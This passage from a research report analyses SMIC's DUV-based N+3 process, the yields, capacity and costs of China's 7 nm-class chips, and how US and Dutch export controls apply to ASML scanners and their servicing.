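| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | – | single exposure |
| M7 to M10 | 128 nm | – | single exposure |
| M11 | 148 nm | – | single exposure |
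| M12 and M13 | 1,920 and 4,600 nm | – | single exposure |

The fins were the hardest to explain. In the processor cores they stand in pairs, and the distance from one pair to the next alternates between 78 and 88 nm. That pattern alone would fit mandrels spaced alternately 110 and 120 nm apart, a complicated and unusual arrangement. The memory cells next to the graphics processor have a different fin pattern. The laboratory concluded that a single set of mandrels spaced 128 nm apart, quadrupled to a grid of about 32 nm, accounts for both patterns. The fit is not exact, because a cell height of 228 nm is not a multiple of 32 nm, so the 128 nm figure is a good reconstruction and not a known part of SMIC's process.

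M0 changed the most from N+2. Its pitch shrank from about 40 nm, which double patterning can reach, to 32.5 nm, which needs more patterning steps. The microscope images show signs of these extra steps. The wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm. Chipmakers form such wires by etching trenches into an insulator and filling them with copper. A slight taper towards the bottom helps the copper fill a trench without leaving holes, but the M0 trenches taper more than those of M1 and M2. The laboratory attributed this to the tight pitch and the depth of the trenches.

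M1 and M2 are also close to the limit of their method. Mandrels for M1 need a pitch of 76 nm, exactly ASML's rated limit, and those for M2 need 80 nm. SMIC chose a 38 nm pitch for M1 because it is two thirds of the gate pitch, which gives three wires for every two gates. TSMC's N6 has one M1 wire per gate, at 57 nm. SMIC's extra wires make it easier to connect the transistors in a cell, but they complicate layout and patterning. TSMC used the same three-to-two ratio in its 5 nm processes and the first version of its 3 nm process, then went back to one wire per gate.

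### Density without finer lines

Much of N+3's density comes from rearranging the cells. Engineers call this design-technology co-optimisation, because cell designers and process developers have to agree on each change.

Using fewer fins per transistor makes the cells shorter. Each cell pairs transistors of two opposite types, N and P, one above the other. The earliest fin processes gave each transistor three or four fins, while N+3 gives it two. At a fin pitch of 32 nm, a third fin for each type would add about 64 nm to a cell that is now 228 nm high. Transistors with fewer fins carry less current, but N+3's tall fins make up for some of the loss.

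With TSMC's N6, designers can use two-fin cells for density and three-fin cells for speed, reserving the faster cells for places where a delay would hold up the whole chip. The laboratory found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest processor core. It attributed this to SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits on China's chip-design software.

Putting the gate contact directly above the working part of the transistor also saves height, but the factory has to place and etch the contact very precisely. On N+3 it is very close to the source and drain contacts, and touching either would ruin the transistor. Older layouts put the gate contact over an insulating strip to one side, where a small misalignment does little harm.

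A third change makes cells narrower. The gap between neighbouring cells, called a diffusion break, takes up one gate pitch on N+3 instead of two. The saving is significant because a NAND gate on N+3 is only three gate pitches wide. If every cell were one gate pitch wider, the density formula would give about 95 million transistors per square millimetre instead of 113 million. However, the narrower gap makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what is next to it. SMIC has to control that effect in the factory and describe it accurately in the software that designers use.

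### Two more steps without EUV

SMIC could use each of these changes only once, so later processes will need other savings. STEEL Team and colleagues based their projections for N+4 and N+5 on the options N+3 leaves unused and on what other companies have already done.

The simplest way to shorten N+4's cells is to run four M0 wires between the power lines instead of five, as N+2 and N6 already do. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would also have to halve the spacing between the N and P types, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC on its 3 nm family. The gate pitch could shrink from 57 to 54 nm, which Intel reached without EUV. Together these changes give the projected cell height of 198 nm and density of 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, near that of TSMC's 5 nm process.

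With shorter cells, more wiring layers would be too fine for self-aligned double patterning (SADP). To keep the same number of M2 wires per cell, the M2 pitch would have to fall to about 35 nm. SADP would then need mandrels at a 70 nm pitch, which is below the optical limit, so M2 would need self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). With three M1 wires for every two gates, the M1 pitch would be 36 nm and its mandrels would need a 72 nm pitch, which is half a nanometre above the limit and too close to it for production. SMIC could avoid SAQP on M1 by switching to one wire per gate at a 54 nm pitch, but the cells would be harder to connect. If it kept the 36 nm pitch, the number of layers using SAQP would double from two to four. The laboratory considers each change plausible on its own but expects the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3.

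N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done on 18A. On N+3, the power lines in M0 are 55 nm wide, more than twice as wide as the signal wires, and run along the top and bottom of every row of cells. To move them, a factory finishes the front of the wafer, bonds it face down to another wafer, and grinds and etches away the silicon from behind, almost to the transistors. It then makes contacts and wiring on the exposed back. Bonding and thinning can distort the wafer, which makes it harder to align the contacts with transistors only tens of nanometres across.

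Moving the power lines off the front of the chip could reduce cell height to 170 nm. At a gate pitch of 53 nm, that gives a density of 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as the faster, less dense cells on Intel's 18A. The M0 wiring on the front could also become a little easier to print, because its pitch would relax to about 34 nm. It would still need quadruple patterning, since twice that pitch is 68 nm, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure. Shrinking the gate pitch further would add little density, since 48 nm has been the practical limit even with EUV. After N+5, Huawei's plans for higher density rely mainly on stacking dies.

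### Laboratory transistors for 3 nm and below

In September 2026, the Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (IMECAS) presented gate-all-around transistors it had made with DUV lithography. In these transistors, current flows through a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate wraps around each one. TSMC uses this structure at 2 nm, and Samsung uses it at 3 nm and 2 nm. DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) described IMECAS's work as a path to chips below 3 nm.

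DUV is enough to make a single stack of silicon sheets because lithography only has to define the stack's outline. A factory normally grows alternating layers of silicon and another material, then etches the other material away. The thickness of the sheets and the gaps between them depend on how the layers grow. The hard part for a DUV factory is placing billions of these stacks close together and connecting them.

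The results show that the transistors work as switches. The main figure is the on/off ratio, which is the current through a transistor when it is on divided by the current that leaks through when it is off. In *Čína má tranzistory, které by konkurovaly 3nm a 2nm procesu*, Olšan reported measured ratios of 760,000 and 970,000 and noted that the transistors' dimensions were unknown.

The ratio is a very poor guide to density. *High-Performance Gate-All-Around Field Effect Transistors Based on Orderly Arrays*, a study of silicon nanowire transistors, reported a ratio more than ten times as high, 10 million, but the wires were 90 nm apart, nearly three times the fin pitch of N+3. Without dimensions, "3 nm" identifies the type of transistor IMECAS made but not how many would fit on a chip.

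IMECAS's design may still help with density indirectly. Dexter (2026) reports in *Китай разработал GAA-транзисторы для производства передовых чипов с помощью DUV* that it allows more space between parts of the transistor without much loss of performance. Wider spacing is easier to print with DUV, and Dexter suggests that the design could eventually make cells shorter. Dexter also reports that the developers do not regard the result as a complete 3 nm process.

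The wiring is still an unsolved problem. Jin (2026) noted in *Китай приблизился к созданию 3-нм микросхем на старых DUV-литографах* that the work deals only with the transistors and leaves out the contacts and M0. On N+3, M0 already needs quadruple patterning. A much denser layer of transistors would need finer wires, cuts and vias above it, and better transistors would not make those easier to print.

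IMECAS seems to have made individual transistors but no test chip, whereas a processor needs billions of transistors with almost no defects. In *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV*, Shilov (2026) estimated that a Chinese 3 nm process was years away.

The institute's own history supports that caution, because its strong transistor research has not been enough to bring Chinese factories level with TSMC. In 2016 the World Intellectual Property Organization listed the 20 largest holders of patents on transistors with fins, and IMECAS came 11th by number and first by quality, according to 中国科协之声's *叶甜春：中国芯，从全面追赶到“你中有我* (2026), an interview with one of the institute's leading researchers. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that an IMECAS team led by Yin Huaxiang had developed 3 nm transistors when the most advanced chips on the market were 7 nm, but SMIC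 is still making 7 nm-class chips.

The Chinese start-up Yuanjiwei is trying to avoid EUV by replacing silicon with two-dimensional semiconductors, sheets one or a few atoms thick, which a gate can control well even when the channel is very short. It opened a pilot line for 8-inch wafers in July 2026 and aims to make chips equivalent to 5 nm within three years, according to TechNews' *中新創啟用首條 2D 半導體試產線！拚三年內擺脫 EUV、實現 5 奈米等效晶片* (2026). "Equivalent" does not specify how many transistors would fit in a square millimetre, and dense chips made of these materials would also need fine wiring.

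## Yield, cost and factory capacity without EUV

Multiple patterning lets SMIC print fine lines on older scanners, but each extra step takes factory time and ruins some dies. The losses are modest for a phone processor and can be severe for an AI accelerator, whose dies are several times larger. China can still make AI chips at low yields, but it needs more wafers and scanner hours to produce the same number of working chips.

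### What the extra steps do to a factory

Each extra exposure adds a mask and another round of processing and inspection, and spacer-based patterning adds rounds of deposition and etching. A factory that relies on multiple patterning therefore needs more of nearly every kind of tool to make the same number of wafers.

Scanners are the hardest of these tools for China to replace. If multiple patterning raises the number of immersion exposures per wafer from 30 to 40, the same scanners can finish only three quarters as many wafers. Each wafer also spends longer in the factory. If each extra exposure and the steps around it take a day, they add ten days to a production time that already runs to months.

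Every added step is also another chance for a particle to land on the wafer, an etch to go too deep or a pattern to be misaligned. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, lists bigger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times among the method's drawbacks. The experts in that article doubt that taking the method further will be worthwhile.

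### Why large dies suffer most

The simplest model of yield needs only two numbers, the area of the die and the density of fatal defects on the wafer:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The average number of defects per die is the die's area times the defect density. If defects land at random, the chance that a die has none is e to the power of minus that average. At a density of 0.5 defects per cm², a phone processor of 140 mm² (1.4 cm²), about the size of the Kirin 9030, has an average of 0.7 defects, so about 50 percent of the dies work. At the same density, an AI die of 600 mm² has an average of 3 defects, so about 5 percent of the dies work.

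The table repeats the calculation for a much cleaner process, with 0.1 defects per cm², and for a die of 400 mm². The number of dies per 300 mm wafer comes from a standard approximation that leaves out incomplete dies at the edge.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Good dies | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² | 449 | 50% | 223 | 87% | 390 |
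| 400 mm² | 143 | 14% | 19 | 67% | 96 |
| 600 mm² | 91 | 5% | 4 or 5 | 55% | 50 |

At 0.5 defects per cm², a wafer yields more than 200 working phone chips but only four or five large AI dies. A factory with that defect density could supply a phone maker and still have almost no AI chips to sell. The sale of Huawei phones therefore doesn't prove that SMIC can make a data-centre chip on the same process at a reasonable cost.

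The model also shows why extra patterning does more harm to large dies. Defects from different steps add up, so 50 extra steps that each leave 0.002 fatal defects per cm² raise the defect density by 0.1 per cm². In an otherwise perfect process, that would ruin 13 percent of the phone dies and 45 percent of the 600 mm² dies.

Real yields can be higher or lower than the model predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several often hit the same die and leave its neighbours intact. AI chips also consist largely of identical cores, so designers can include a few spares and switch off faulty ones. Both effects raise yields more for large dies than for small ones. But the model covers only random defects. It leaves out misaligned patterns that ruin a whole wafer, and dies that work but are too slow or use too much power to sell.

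### Reported yields for N+2 and N+3

SMIC does not publish yields for its 7 nm-class processes, so the figures in circulation come from press reports, anonymous tips and analysts' assumptions.

The lowest yield figure is for the Ascend 910B, an AI chip that Huawei has ordered from both TSMC and SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* covered a press report that only about 20 percent of the SMIC-made chips worked. The outlet doubted the number because production at that yield would make no financial sense, and it suspected that the original reporter had misunderstood a source. It is also unclear which process the figure describes, because this article gives SMIC's second-generation 7 nm process, N+2, while another teardown report from Tom's Hardware gives N+1.

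The highest yield figure is a rumour that 60 to 70 percent of chips work on what a Chinese tipster called SMIC's 5 nm process, presumably N+3. According to Wccftech, a technology news site, a second tipster with an unnamed source in China said the rumour was made up. The rumour seems to predate the first phones with N+3 chips. The research group Epoch AI also uses 70 percent, for the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 on N+2, but only as an assumption in a worked example.

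These figures can't be compared directly because they refer to dies of very different sizes. The 910B die measures about 665 mm², judging by Epoch AI's figure for the Ascend 910C, which joins two of them. Solving the formula for defect density gives the value implied by each figure. The rumour about N+3 did not specify a die, so the table assumes a phone processor of 140 mm².

| Chip and process | Yield | Basis | Implied defects per cm² | Implied yield for a 400 mm² die |
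|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, N+2 or N+1 | 20% | press report, doubted | 0.24 | 38% |
| Kirin 9020, N+2 | 70% | analysts' assumption | 0.26 | 35% |
| phone processor, N+3 | 60–70% | rumour, disputed | 0.25–0.36 | 23–36% |

A 20 percent yield on the large die and a 70 percent yield on the small one imply nearly the same defect density, so a single factory could have both yields. This agreement makes about 0.25 defects per cm² a reasonable working figure for SMIC, but it doesn't confirm either yield, because all of this evidence is weak. The objection that a 20 percent yield makes no financial sense is less convincing for Huawei than for most companies, because Huawei has no better legal supplier.

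Other sources describe the yields without giving a number. In December 2025 Tom's Hardware quoted Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, who expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3. He inferred this from the tight metal pitch, not from a count of working dies. In March 2026 Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters report, cited analysts who said SMIC's 7 nm yields were still weak. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) called them "low and inconsistent" and blamed pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs on tools not meant for them. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reported that the investment bank had halved its forecast for revenue from Chinese AI chips because of concerns about yields.

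Sales of Ascend chips up to 2025 are a poor measure of SMIC's yields because many of those chips used dies made by TSMC. Government sources told the think tank CSIS that TSMC made more than two million 910B dies that ended up with Huawei before US sanctions stopped the trade, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

### N+3 in the data centre

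TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (17 March 2026) concluded that N+3 had produced a good phone chip but would not be "a viable solution for data center AI chips". TechInsights expected low yields on much larger dies because of the limits of DUV and because the process was new, and suggested that China might continue with N+3 for national pride.

If Epoch AI is right, Huawei was already using N+3 for that purpose, to make the dies for its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI reports that the 950PR version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. A second version, the 950DT, uses the same compute die and was due in the fourth quarter. The evidence that the 950 uses N+3 is weaker than the evidence for the Kirin 9030, because no laboratory has published measurements of a 950 die.

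TechInsights' argument about large dies still holds, because Huawei has avoided making them. The 910C had two dies of about 665 mm², while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. At 0.26 defects per cm², the change would double the yield, from about 18 to 35 percent. But each accelerator now contains 40 percent less logic silicon, which limits how much computing it can do. Huawei also needs to package two dies together to get even that much.

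Huawei would need few wafers for the 950PR even at a yield of 35 percent, which would be poor for a commercial foundry. It reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them in 2026, which requires 1.5 million good dies. At about 50 good dies per wafer, that takes 30,000 wafers, or 2,500 a month. Even at 0.5 defects per cm², with 19 good dies per wafer, it would take about 6,500 a month, plus extra to cover packaging losses. SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity is many times larger.

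Huawei's plans suggest that it is satisfied with N+3, or at least sees no better option. Epoch AI expects Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 960, to use the same process. In September 2026 Huawei brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026).

Some smaller designers instead accept lower performance to get steadier yields and supply. MetaX, a Chinese maker of AI processors, uses N+1 and 12 nm processes for this reason, according to *China's AI Accelerators*, by Morgan Stanley analysts Chan, Yu and colleagues.

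### How many wafers SMIC can make

SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. According to American Affairs, SMIC seems to have enough ASML scanners to run each of its two advanced Shanghai factories, SN1 and SN2, at about 35,000 wafers a month, or 70,000 in total. SN1 probably reached about 35,000 in 2025.

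The two estimates are fairly consistent. A full SN1 and a partly equipped SN2 would give about 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and both estimates put SMIC's total between 60,000 and 80,000 a month one or two years after that. American Affairs also suggests that China as a whole could approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, once Hua Hong's and Huawei's factories contribute. That looks too high for 7 nm-class wafers. Hua Hong plans only a few thousand, so Huawei's factories would have to supply more than 20,000, and there is no public evidence that they do.

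Much lower numbers in the press usually refer to AI chips alone. Morgan Stanley expects SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027, and in SemiAnalysis's baseline, Ascend dies require at most 20,000. A press report copied in the forum *Chinese semiconductor thread II* put the 2025 plan for the 910B at 7,000.

Phone chips take up much of the rest. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 310 working Kirin dies. If Huawei needs 40 million phone processors a year, making them would take almost 11,000 wafers a month, several times as many as the 950PR requires. The Kirin 9050 Pro stacks two dies, so it needs nearly twice as much silicon per phone.

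Other designers compete for SMIC's remaining 7nm capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. American Affairs reports that by late 2025 SMIC had agreed to give a limited share to companies such as Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads, which US sanctions had cut off from TSMC, and would give them more in 2026. The smaller firms therefore face a wafer shortage, even though Huawei's accelerators need only a modest part of the total capacity.

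SMIC has little spare capacity. Its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and it told customers to expect higher prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That rate covers the whole company, including its much larger business in older chips. In November, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

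TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) shows that the capacity of TSMC's newest process alone will soon exceed SMIC's entire 7 nm-class capacity.

### The spread of SMIC's process

For years SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make 7 nm chips. In March 2026 four people told Reuters that Huali Microelectronics, the contract chipmaking arm of Hua Hong Group, was preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Three of the sources said Huawei was helping, and one said Biren was already using the line for prototypes.

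Reuters could not find out how Huali had acquired the process. In June, STEEL Team and colleagues wrote that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali on government orders. They did not name a source, and neither company has confirmed the claim. It is plausible because Fab 6 had previously made nothing finer than 22 nm, and moving to 7 nm in about a year would be very hard without someone else's process. Heise online had also thought it likely that Huali was adopting SMIC's process.

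A licence saves years of development, but Huali still has to adjust every step to its own machines, some of them from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, and find the causes of its own defects. Its first wafers will probably have fewer good dies than SMIC's.

In the near term, the spread of the process to other companies matters more for sanctions than for output. STEEL Team and colleagues point out that restrictions on SMIC alone do less once other companies know the same process. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department told American toolmakers to stop shipments to Hua Hong's Fab 6 and to a second Hua Hong plant, Fab 8a, which seems to be under construction. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) also reports that Huawei plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

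Huawei is also building its own factories, the least certain part of China's capacity. American Affairs describes a large complex in Shenzhen that could begin commercial production at 7 nm as early as 2026, after which Huawei might move most of its advanced chips there. Huawei is a private company and reveals very little, so dates for these factories are, according to the article, far less reliable than those for SMIC. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) relays a claim that Huawei controls at least 11 factories behind state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. Several of these would make memory or older chips, so the total is a poor measure of 7 nm capacity.

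### Cost per wafer and per working die

There is no reliable public estimate of what an N+2 or N+3 wafer costs SMIC. The most widely circulated figure, 50 percent above the cost with EUV, comes from the same anonymous tipster who disputed the yield rumour, so it is useful only as an illustration.

The cost of a working die depends on both wafer cost and yield. If an SMIC wafer costs 50 percent more than TSMC's and has 0.26 defects per cm² compared with TSMC's 0.1, a good 140 mm² die costs about 1.9 times as much as TSMC's. The ratio rises to 2.8 for a 400 mm² die and 3.9 for a 600 mm² die. For large dies, SMIC's lower yield adds more to the cost than its more expensive wafers do.

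The extra cost implied by these ratios is small compared with the price of an accelerator. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. If those wafers produced the two million dies that CSIS's sources counted, each die cost about $250. At 0.1 defects per cm², a wafer holds about 41 good dies of that size, which puts the price of a TSMC wafer near $10,000. An SMIC wafer at $15,000 with a 20 percent yield would give 16 good dies at about $940 each. An accelerator with two SMIC dies would therefore cost roughly $1,400 more to make than one with two TSMC dies. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000.

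The press report in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* gives much higher costs, 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for a 910B and 110,000 yuan for a 910C, and attributes them to low yield. Logic dies could account for only a small part of these costs. Either memory, packaging and testing make up the rest, or the figures are too high.

### What state support changes

SMIC can sell dies that cost three times as much as TSMC's, which a private foundry competing with TSMC on price could not do. US rules keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for many Chinese designers, and Beijing encourages companies to buy Chinese accelerators, so SMIC can pass on much of its extra cost. Buyers can apparently afford this, since Chan and colleagues estimate that a Chinese accelerator costs 30 to 60 percent less to own and run than the Nvidia chips available in China, although their bank does business with companies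 it covers.

SMIC's profit more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, on record revenue of $3.19 billion. Low yields on advanced chips are not ruining the company, but its accounts don't show whether the 7 nm lines make money or are subsidized by sales of older chips.

The state also supplies capital that does not need a quick return. The third phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and a separate venture fund launched in late 2025 may raise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and similar technologies, with a horizon of 15 to 20 years, according to American Affairs. The chip fund has disbursed money slowly since earlier corruption scandals. Local governments also invest. In September 2026, state-owned companies in the city of Wuxi set up a 6 billion yuan vehicle to buy 20 percent of a new Hua Hong factory, according to *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into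 Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). The factory will make speciality chips rather than 7 nm processors, but the deal is an example of public shareholders taking on part of a plant's cost.

Subsidies can make a process worth running at yields that a commercial foundry would reject. They can cover the cost of wasted silicon, but the scanner time spent on it is still lost. At a yield of 35 percent, SMIC cannot sell almost two thirds of the AI dies it exposes on a wafer, and it has to get any additional scanners of the same quality from abroad.

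## The imported scanners and the rules on selling and servicing them

SMIC prints its 7 nm-class chips on immersion scanners from ASML, and no Chinese machine has yet replaced them in volume production. Export rules block sales of EUV machines and of ASML's newest immersion models to all of China. Many Chinese factories can still buy an older immersion model that prints 7 nm chips, and ASML still repairs scanners in the country. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to stop both these sales and the repairs.

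### The installed fleet

By one count, China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. That number is much more plausible for immersion scanners alone than for all DUV machines. In October 2025 the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published sales data from ASML and four other toolmakers. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and 59 percent, or about 247, went to China, more in one year than the 180 counted over four. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. If ASML sold about as many immersion scanners in 2024 as the 131 it shipped in 2025, China received about 90 that year, half of the 180.

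The models have similar basic optics, but the newer ones align patterns more accurately and work faster, which matters most for multiple patterning. The table lists what the committee believes each model can make.

| ASML model | Finest node | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 5 nm, in some cases 3 nm, probably at reduced yields | blocked for the whole country |
| NXT:1980i | 7 nm, possibly finer at a large loss of efficiency | blocked only for advanced factories |
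| NXT:1970i | 7 nm | same rule as the 1980i, but ASML has retired the model |

Chinese companies responded to the block on the newest models by buying the next best, the NXT:1980i. Their orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The buyers said they wanted the 1980i for older kinds of chip, which is plausible because the machine is useful in a 28 nm factory.

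China probably has far more immersion scanners than its 7 nm production needs. Suppose a scanner makes 4,000 exposures a day and each wafer needs 40 of them. One scanner could then process 100 wafers a day, or about 3,000 a month. The 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026 would need about 20 scanners, or 40 if they ran at half that speed. Most of the fleet therefore works on older chips and memory, and whether some of it could move to advanced lines is important for the controls.

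### ASML's sales to China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's business range from a fifth to well over half, mainly because they cover different years and count different things.

| Period | China's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29% | number of lithography machines |
| 2023 | 44% | number of lithography machines |
| 2024 | 59% | number of lithography machines |
| 2024 | 36% | revenue |
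| First quarter of 2025 | 24% | revenue |
| 2025 | about 33% | revenue from machines alone |
| 2026, forecast in October | about 20% | revenue |

The two figures for 2024 describe the same sales. China buys no EUV machines, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so its share of the machines ASML sells is larger than its share of ASML's revenue. Total revenue also includes servicing, which the machine figure excludes. In 2024 ASML's chief executive expected China to provide a bit over 25 percent of machine revenue in 2025. China's share was close to that in the first quarter but much higher in later quarters.

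ASML gave the forecast of 20 percent for 2026 in its third-quarter results, which Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that demand in China was still strong and that new factories would support it in 2027 and beyond. China's share can fall even if its purchases hold up, because AI has raised demand elsewhere for ASML's most expensive machines.

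### How the rules developed

The first barrier came in 2019, when the Netherlands, under American pressure, withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China. It has not allowed any such shipment since.

In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, which names companies that American firms may supply only with a licence. The terms were mild, because officials would by default refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge everything else case by case. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, according to the House Select Committee. The department approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned. The approved tools were very probably for older chips, although many kinds of tool can be used for both old and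 new processes.

Much broader US rules followed in October 2022. They covered equipment for making logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, and advanced memory. They also barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make such chips, even if the tools came from another country.

These rules could not stop Dutch or Japanese companies from selling their own machines, so the United States pressed both governments to restrict exports. Japan began requiring licences for a list of advanced chipmaking tools in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same that September for immersion scanners with a single-machine overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. The Dutch rule covers the NXT:2000i and all newer models, and sales of those models to China had stopped by early 2024.

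The NXT:1980i is slightly less accurate and falls outside that rule. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over it because it contains American parts, but required a licence only for sales to advanced factories. The Dutch government took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i in September 2024.

In December 2024 the United States issued a new foreign direct product rule, which extended its controls to machines made abroad using American technology. A chip on a circuit board can be enough to bring a machine under the rule, and nearly every complex tool contains such a chip. The rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, so it largely does not apply to ASML and Tokyo Electron.

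Since then the Commerce Department has mostly added companies and factories to its restrictions, such as the two Hua Hong plants it cut off in April 2026. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any firm at least half owned by a listed company, but that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

### Banning a machine and banning a buyer

Country-wide rules ban sales of EUV machines and the newest immersion scanners to any buyer in China. The NXT:1980i comes under an entity-based rule, which bans sales only to particular companies or factories.

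Country-wide US controls cover more than three dozen types of tool that are useful only for advanced production. Most etchers, deposition machines and older scanners can work on chips of many generations, so banning them from the whole country would also hit factories that make chips for cars and washing machines. For these tools, officials chose entity-based rules, which apply to particular companies or factories, so that Chinese factories could keep making older chips.

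Entity-based rules are easier to evade. Before listing a factory, the government has to identify it and establish what it makes, and in the meantime a new company can buy the same equipment. SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn, three chipmakers that the House Select Committee links to Huawei, were added to the Entity List only in December 2024. By then each was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five large toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. One state-owned group in Shenzhen owns SwaySure, Pengxinxu, the toolmaker SiCarrier and another Huawei-linked factory that was listed in 2022.

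According to its accounts, Lam, which makes etching and deposition machines, got 29 percent of its Chinese revenue from companies already under US restrictions in 2023 and 7 percent in 2024. The share from companies restricted later, by February 2025, rose from about 10 percent to 52 percent. The committee concluded that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted companies to substitutes, but did not claim that anyone broke the law. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. A new factory buys most of its tools while it is being fitted out, so the newer companies' orders would have jumped anyway.

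The rules also shifted business from American toolmakers to foreign ones. From 2022 to 2024, the three American firms' sales to companies under restrictions at the time fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment and services, and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. Most of those sales needed no American licence. China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers that year, 66 percent more than in 2022.

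The most direct way around the rules would be to order an NXT:1980i scanner for a 28 nm line and use it to make 7 nm chips. The committee warned that this could be happening but documented no case. Scanners are hard to move secretly because they are large and need careful installation. A factory could more easily leave one in place and change what it prints.

### What servicing involves

A scanner needs constant maintenance to stay accurate. Its laser fires thousands of electric discharges a second through a mixture of gases. The discharges wear down the electrodes and contaminate the gas, so technicians refresh the gas often and replace the discharge chamber from time to time. The ultraviolet light slowly damages windows and lenses. In an immersion scanner, the water can carry particles and traces of resist, which collect around the lens and on the table that holds the wafer. The table also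 wears, and a worn spot bends the wafer slightly, which spoils focus and overlay.

Some of the servicing is routine, and a factory's own technicians can learn it. Spare parts are a bigger problem because few companies make them. Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan make the lasers, and Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors. Factories also depend on ASML's software. The lens warms up during a run, which shifts the image, and every wafer has small distortions, so the scanner continually measures and corrects for these effects. When the corrections stop working, ASML's field engineers trace the fault with the company's own diagnostic tools and recalibrate the machine.

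Without this support, a scanner would probably become less accurate well before it stopped working, and the finest layers would be affected first. Suppose a cut mask has 6 nm to spare on either side and errors follow a bell curve. If the typical overlay error (one standard deviation) is 2 nm, about 0.3 percent of cuts miss. If wear raises it to 3 nm, about 4.6 percent miss. Both rates are far too high for real production, because a chip has a great many cuts, but the example shows how steeply failures rise with one nanometre of lost accuracy.

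A factory could slow the decline by moving worn scanners to coarser layers and stripping some machines to repair others, but both measures reduce capacity. With perhaps 180 machines or more to draw on, China could keep its few dozen most important scanners running for some time, though factories that make older chips would lose capacity. How long this could last would depend on China's stocks of lasers and other parts and on how well Chinese suppliers can copy them.

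ASML can still do much of this servicing. US rules stop American citizens from servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories without a licence, but in most cases they do not stop ASML's other engineers. One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. The House Select Committee found that ASML had applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. None of the applications the committee reviewed had been approved, but ASML could often supply the same customers from the Netherlands.

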